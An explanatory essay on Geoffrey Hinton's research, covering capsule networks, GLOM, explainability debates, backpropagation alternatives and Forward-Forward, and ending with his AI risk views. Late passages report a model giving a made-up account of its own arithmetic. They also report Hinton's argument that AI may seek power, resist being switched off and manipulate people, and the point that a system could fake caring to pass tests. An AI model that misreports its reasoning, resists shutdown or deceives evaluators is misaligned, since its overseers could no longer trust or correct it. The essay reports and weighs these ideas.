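Hinton's team had reported that matrix capsules were harder to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to an image. Mitterreiter and colleagues cite two later studies (Michels and colleagues, 2019; Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2021) which found that attackers could fool capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones. They also cite a 2020 study by Gu and Tresp, in which removing the routing made a capsule network better at recognising rotated and stretched images. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (2021), Gu, Tresp and Hu examined the design's components separately. Some components helped on one task and hurt on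 another, and capsules had no general advantage over a suitable convolutional network.

The claim that capsule networks can be small has held up better. Heinsen (2019), in *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains*, changed the routing so that a whole is credited for the parts it uses and penalized for those it ignores. His network cut the error on smallNORB to 0.9%, about a third below that of Hinton's matrix capsules, with somewhat fewer adjustable numbers (272,000) and a sixth as many passes through the training data. He also set records at judging the sentiment of film reviews with a capsule network of only 140,000 adjustable numbers. But that network worked on the output of GPT-2, a far larger language model, which had already done much of the processing of the text.

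The evidence is weaker for the hope that capsules would need less training data. Levi and van der Wilk trained the 2017 capsule design and a small modern convolutional network on between 100 and 60,000 synthetic images of characters made of lines. With few examples, the convolutional network was significantly more accurate. The two networks did about equally well when they received a description of the lines instead of the raw image, but a transformer that received the exact position of every line did better than both. Combining parts into wholes may therefore be a good way to reduce the data needed, but routing was not the best way to combine them. The experiment used only synthetic images and did not test later capsule designs.

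### Repairs and Hinton's revisions

Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2021), in *Limitation of Capsule Networks*, found a flaw that was easier to repair. They proved that neither original routing method can distinguish an input from its negative. Reversing the sign of every input reverses every prediction and output. The scalar product of two reversed arrows is unchanged, so the shares stay the same. The length of the output also stays the same, and the network uses only that length to choose its answer. The first capsule layer avoids the problem because it receives only positive numbers, but deeper layers do not. Adding a learned constant (a bias) to each whole's total breaks the symmetry. In tests on 1,200 networks, this made training more stable and allowed deeper networks.

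*Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (2019), by Kosiorek, Teh and Hinton, made larger changes. It reversed the direction of prediction, so the network predicts the poses of the nose and mouth from the face. Training reduces the mismatch between these predictions and the parts the network has found. A second network takes all the parts together and infers the objects, which replaces the repeated rounds of routing. The system learned without labels and set a record for sorting images that way.

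When Hinton presented it in February 2020, he told the audience to forget the previous versions: "they were all wrong, but this one's right". AIhub's *AAAI20 Turing award session* (2020) reports that the line entertained the crowd, so it was partly a joke. It was also quite a concession, because he had told WIRED just over two years earlier that capsules finally worked well.

A year later Hinton proposed another design, GLOM. Sara Sabour, who led the 2017 work, explains why in her doctoral thesis, *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (Sabour, 2025). The earlier networks, including the 2019 version, gave each capsule a fixed type, such as "nose", and assumed that each region of the image held at most one object of each type. A network for thousands of kinds of objects would need thousands of capsules in every layer.

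GLOM divides the image into small patches and gives each patch one vector for each level of description, instead of reserving capsules for particular types. A patch on the tip of a nose might have one vector for the nostril, one for the nose and one for the face. The network compares the vectors of neighbouring patches and adjusts them over several steps. All the patches of the nose should settle on the same nose vector, and all the patches of the face on the same face vector. These islands of matching vectors represent the parts and wholes, so the network does not need routing. Hinton published GLOM as a proposal, without a working system.

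### Capsules in 2025 and 2026

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found in 2022 that the number of capsule papers per year had levelled off after rapid early growth, although the leading conferences were still accepting more of them each year. In 2025 Levi and van der Wilk wrote that capsule networks had "largely been forgotten" in favour of convolution and attention. Sabour says the original routing needed a lot of computation, which limited its use on larger, more realistic datasets. Her recent research has been on building three-dimensional scenes from photographs. Hinton does not appear to have given a public verdict on capsules since GLOM.

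Most of the continuing research is specialised. *FastCaps* (2025) describes how to trim a capsule network and simplify its routing so that it runs on reconfigurable chips. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) applies the 2017 routing to fruit recognition, with datasets of 2,633 to 55,244 images. The largest dataset shows fruit already cut out on a white background, the kind of image that has always suited capsules. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) combines many small capsule networks on the grounds that they do especially well with little data, but Levi and van der Wilk measured the opposite. *CapsID* (2026) uses routing outside vision, to assign short codes to the items in a recommendation system.

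A few researchers have also pursued GLOM. Sabour considers the Visual Parser the closest anyone has come to building it. This 2021 system passes information up and down between parts and wholes, and Sabour says it set a record for detecting objects. In *Modern GLOM*, Modi and Rawat (2026) still describe a working implementation as elusive. Their earlier attempt depended on copying a large pretrained network, and its internal descriptions collapsed into one another when they trained it to classify images. They report that a new version can learn from a single training image and represent several levels of parts and wholes, but have left the measurements for a later paper.

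## The 2018 interview and the case for brain-like computing

Simonite's second piece, *Google's AI guru wants computers to think more like brains*, appeared in December 2018. He interviewed Hinton in Montreal, at a G7 conference where more than 200 experts discussed how to adopt AI responsibly. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a forensic science paper, quotes at length two of Hinton's answers about regulation. Critics replied the same month.

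### Whether AI should have to explain itself

Hinton told Simonite that he was no expert on social policy, but that he did have relevant expertise on whether regulators should require companies to be able to explain how their AI systems work. He thought this would be "a complete disaster", because people can't explain most of what they do either. An employer chooses a candidate partly on measurable things and partly on gut feeling. If you ask the employer to explain the choice, Hinton said, "you are forcing them to make up a story". A neural network that detects pedestrians has a similar problem, because its knowledge consists of a billion learned numbers. If simple rules could identify a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that task long ago.

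Hinton wanted regulators to judge AI by its results, as people judge one another. They would run experiments to find out whether a system is biased, or whether self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. A year earlier, he had said that AI's challenge to regulators would be "a big issue" (Sharp, 2017, *Google's Hinton says AI poses new challenges to regulators*).

Some scientific evidence supports his premise. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites experiments in which split-brain patients, whose brain halves surgeons have disconnected, often make up explanations. Google's Peter Norvig made the same argument in Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*. He said people decide first, and the explanation they give when asked "may not be the true explanation". He suggested that engineers might train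 a second system to explain the first, which would leave AI in much the same position as people.

In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) cite the interview for the view that regulators should look only at performance, and say that few people share it. They grant that the law treats people in a similar way, punishing them for what they do and not for what they think. But they say society still expects people to give logical reasons, wherever their thoughts came from.

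Such reasons can be useful without describing what happened in the brain. In Sarkar's *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022), an employee explains that they were late because their bus was cancelled. A manager can check that without an account of the employee's neurons. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) adds that even if people infer their reasons afterwards, often wrongly, putting them into words constrains how they think and act later.

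Tim Miller, a computer scientist who studies explanation, replied in 2019 that social values such as ethics and trust were more important reasons to want explanations than regulation was, according to Sokol and Flach's summary. If a bank's program decides 95% of loan applications correctly, an applicant among the other 5% still needs to know the grounds for a refusal in order to dispute it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) also lists this need to contest important decisions, and adds that explanations can alert people to unexpected kinds of failure. Miller's earlier research suggests that explaining a decision may be easier than Hinton implied. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and a bank can answer that without listing every weight in its network.

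Heather Roff of the University of Cambridge made a different objection in a set of expert replies that Hessie Jones collected for Forbes. She called Hinton's stance "a dangerous position to take", arguing that technical choices have social and political consequences that scientists can't leave to others. Her criticism of his disclaimer about policy is fair, but it doesn't address his claim that explanations are unreliable.

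Hinton's choice of example also helped his case, because nobody knows how to write an accurate pedestrian detector that people can follow step by step. But Sokol and Flach, drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, report that transparent models can match opaque ones on data in tables, such as the incomes and debts in a loan application, if engineers prepare the data carefully. In those cases a regulator could demand a real explanation with little loss of accuracy.

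American courts already practise something like Hinton's approach. TrueAllele is a program that helps assess whether a defendant's DNA is present in a mixed sample, and its maker treats the code as a trade secret. Courts have largely accepted its results based on validation studies. The forensic paper sets out the argument of the legal scholar Imwinkelried, who thinks they are right to admit the evidence but worries about cases unlike those in the studies. If a defendant can show that the tests left out a relevant condition, he would require the company either to let the defence test the program under that condition or to hand over the code. Hinton's proposal has the same limit, since even a good test record covers only the situations someone thought to test.

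Research on neural networks has since supported part of his comparison with people. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. This was a made-up story of the kind Hinton had described. But the researchers could find the actual method by looking inside the model, which nobody can yet do for an employer's gut feeling.

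### Why backpropagation is hard to find in a brain

Hinton thought that neural networks, like people, couldn't explain themselves, but he doubted that they learned the way people do. *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* records that he told Axios in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and didn't think it was how the brain works. Capsules still used backpropagation, and replacing it was a more radical project.

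Five months before the Montreal interview, Hinton and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Toronto published a test of the alternatives to backpropagation. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro et al., 2018) identifies two serious objections to backpropagation as a theory of the brain. The first concerns how errors travel backward from layer to layer. If δ is the errors in one layer and W is the weights leading up to it, backpropagation calculates the errors in the layer below from Wᵀδ, which uses the same weights in reverse. A brain would need a second set of connections running backward, each exactly as strong as its forward counterpart, and no known process would keep the two sets matched.

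The second objection is that the errors pass down the network without changing the units' activity at the time, whereas known feedback in the brain does affect the activity of neurons. Hinton raised a related timing problem in an interview published by the investment firm Radical Ventures. Someone watching a video can't stop after each frame to run their brain backward, because the next frame has already arrived.

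A local learning rule avoids these problems by using only information available at the connection itself. The simplest example, Δw = ηxy, strengthens a connection when the neurons at its two ends, with activities x and y, are active together. But local information does not directly show whether strengthening a connection near the bottom of the network would improve the final answer.

Bartunov and colleagues tested two partial solutions. One, feedback alignment, sends errors backward through fixed random weights, so the backward weights don't have to match the forward ones. This can work because the forward weights adjust during training until the random feedback becomes useful. The method still needs a separate channel for errors.

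Target propagation sends down desired activities instead of errors. An extra set of connections, g, learns roughly to undo each layer's calculation. Starting from the correct label, g works out what each lower layer should have been doing, and each layer then adjusts its own weights to come closer to its target. In the version they mainly studied, the target for layer l is

target(l) = h(l) + g(target(l+1)) − g(h(l+1)),

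where h is a layer's actual activity. If the layer above has already reached its target, the last two terms cancel and the lower layer has nothing to correct, even when g is inaccurate.

The existing version still used backpropagation to set the target for one layer near the top, so the team also built a "simplified" version that did without it. They also stopped most of their networks from copying feature detectors across the image, as convolutional networks do, because neurons have no known way to share exact weights. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs, some of the brain-like methods came close to backpropagation. On ImageNet they did not:

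| Learning method | First guess wrong | Correct label not in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Target propagation, simplified | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Target propagation, best version | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Feedback alignment | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| Backpropagation | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| Backpropagation, convolutional network | 63.9% | 40.2% |

A random first guess among 1,000 categories would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so simplified target propagation had learned very little. The team had looked for network designs that suited target propagation, so the comparison did not favour backpropagation. However, all the networks were small, and even the convolutional one made more than twice as many top-five errors as AlexNet had in 2012. The team called their results "largely negative" but thought it was too early to conclude that target propagation could never work on ImageNet, because it might need different designs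 or more careful tuning. By November another group had published *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018).

### The Forward-Forward algorithm

In November 2022 Hinton proposed his own replacement for backpropagation, the Forward-Forward algorithm. It runs real data and false data forward through the network, with no backward pass, and each layer learns by itself to tell them apart.

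*Graph Neural Networks Go Forward-Forward* (2023) describes how Hinton made the two kinds of data by writing a label into an unused corner of each image. A picture of a 7 labelled "7" was real data, and the same picture labelled "4" was false. Since only the label differs, a layer has to learn which features of the image go with which label to tell the two apart.

Each layer has a score called goodness, the sum of its squared activities. Training raises this score for real data and lowers it for false data. *Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives the formula for the probability p that the data are real:

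p = σ(Σ yⱼ² − θ),

where yⱼ is the activity of unit j, θ is a threshold, and σ is the logistic function, as in matrix capsules. Suppose the threshold is 4 and three units have activities of 1, 2 and 0.5. The goodness is 5.25 and p is 0.78. If the false label reduces the second activity to 1, goodness falls to 2.25 and p to 0.15.

For an ordinary active unit, the resulting change to a weight is 2η(1 − p)xy with real data and −2ηpxy with false data. This is close to the simple local rule above, because the change depends on the activity at the connection's two ends and one number, p, that the whole layer shares. Before passing its activities on, the layer rescales them to a standard length. Otherwise the next layer could recognise real data from its larger total activity alone, and would learn nothing new. To classify an unlabelled image, the network tries each label in turn and picks the one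 with the highest goodness.

Hinton reported that Forward-Forward had an error of 1.37% on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10. *The Cascaded Forward Algorithm for Neural Network Training* (2023) lists these figures alongside those from an attempt to reproduce them, which had higher errors of 2.02% and 46%. In the same comparison, an older method that sends errors directly from the output to every layer through random weights matched Hinton's result on digits and had an error of 34% on CIFAR-10. So Forward-Forward was not the most accurate alternative to backpropagation, even on small images.

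Others have improved it a great deal. Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025) were the first to use it successfully on ImageNet, in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*. Their network's first guess was right 51.6% of the time, and its top five guesses included the correct label 75.2% of the time. That is far better than any result in the 2018 study and slightly better than the runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet contest, though well behind AlexNet. But the network was convolutional, so it relied on the copied weights that Bartunov and colleagues had ruled out as unlike a brain.

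Forward-forward learning still performs worse than backpropagation. Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, reached 73.0% accuracy on a 100-category version of ImageNet, about 15 points below backpropagation. They cut the gap to 3.6 points by letting errors pass backward within blocks of layers, which brings back some of what Hinton had wanted to remove. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) reports that the gap widens on real photographs as the number of categories grows, although artificial test data had suggested the opposite. A likely reason is that each layer is trained only to separate real from false data, not to produce output that is useful to the layers above it.

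Besides accuracy, Hinton wanted a method suited to cheap, low-power analogue hardware, and this is probably the best remaining argument for it. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains that backpropagation needs an exact description of the calculation it is correcting. Digital chips provide one, but analogue hardware varies from one device to the next, as brains do. A local rule can train such hardware without an exact description, and it can also work with very simple signals. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes a version whose units switch randomly on or off, with an estimated energy saving of 10 to 100 times and only a small further loss of accuracy.

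### Why Hinton changed his mind

About six months after proposing Forward-Forward, Hinton was warning that digital networks might learn better than brains do. The advantage he had in mind depends on the exactness of digital computers. Engineers can run n copies of a network with identical weights, give each copy different data, and average the corrections:

w ← w − η × (1/n) Σₖ ∂Eₖ/∂w,

where Eₖ is the error of copy k. After each update, every copy has learned from what all of them saw. This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. No two brains have the same connections, so a person can't pass on knowledge by sending someone a list of their strengths. People have to use words, and Hinton told Fortune (2024) that teaching someone quantum mechanics this way is "a long, painful process". A network running on analogue hardware that varies from chip to chip would have the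 same trouble. The low-power machines he had been designing for would therefore give up the advantage that now worried him.

This was a large change. In December 2018, the month of Simonite's interview, VentureBeat reported in a headline that Hinton and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at any intellectual task, was nowhere close. Language models were a major reason his view changed. According to Fortune, Hinton became alarmed when a chatbot correctly explained why a joke he had invented was funny. He took this kind of ability as a sign that such systems understand what they say.

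Hinton expects networks to become more intelligent than people if they understand and can pool what thousands of copies learn. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises his further argument that a system with almost any goal will find it useful to gain power and avoid being switched off, and may come to see people as obstacles. It would not need a body, because such systems "can certainly get us to pull levers", he said in a video talk that Fortune (2023) reported. He added that he wasn't sure there was a solution. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with these concerns, but that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help.

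Some steps of this argument are better supported than others. Companies do share learning between copies of a network during training, and this lets a model absorb far more text than anyone could read. It doesn't show that the model will seek power, which depends on the goals training gives it. Hinton's forecasts have also been wrong before. Digital Watch reports that he has admitted his 2016 prediction that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years was too early by about a factor of three.

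Disconnect, a technology blog, disputes Hinton's claim about understanding. It says many researchers think he has fallen for the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies sound human. It also argues that a network modelled on the brain need not work the way the brain does. The second point is sound, but it does not address half of Hinton's case, because the advantage he fears comes from a way in which digital networks differ from brains.

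His latest proposal is more hopeful. In an interview published on 30 December 2025, he told Zhao (2025), who chairs the technology outlet TMTPost, that the safest path was to design superintelligent systems to care about people. His model is a mother's care for her child, and another version of the interview is titled *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Engineers would still need a way to train such an instinct and check that it was real. The performance tests he recommended in 2018 might not be enough to check this, since a system that only pretended to care could pass them.

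Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created ImageNet, rejects the way people often discuss such dangers. "Let's bring science, not science fiction, back to the AI debate," she said, according to R&D World, and she described AI as a tool. In the same report, Hinton attacked the industry's comparison of AI development to an accelerator and regulation to the brakes.
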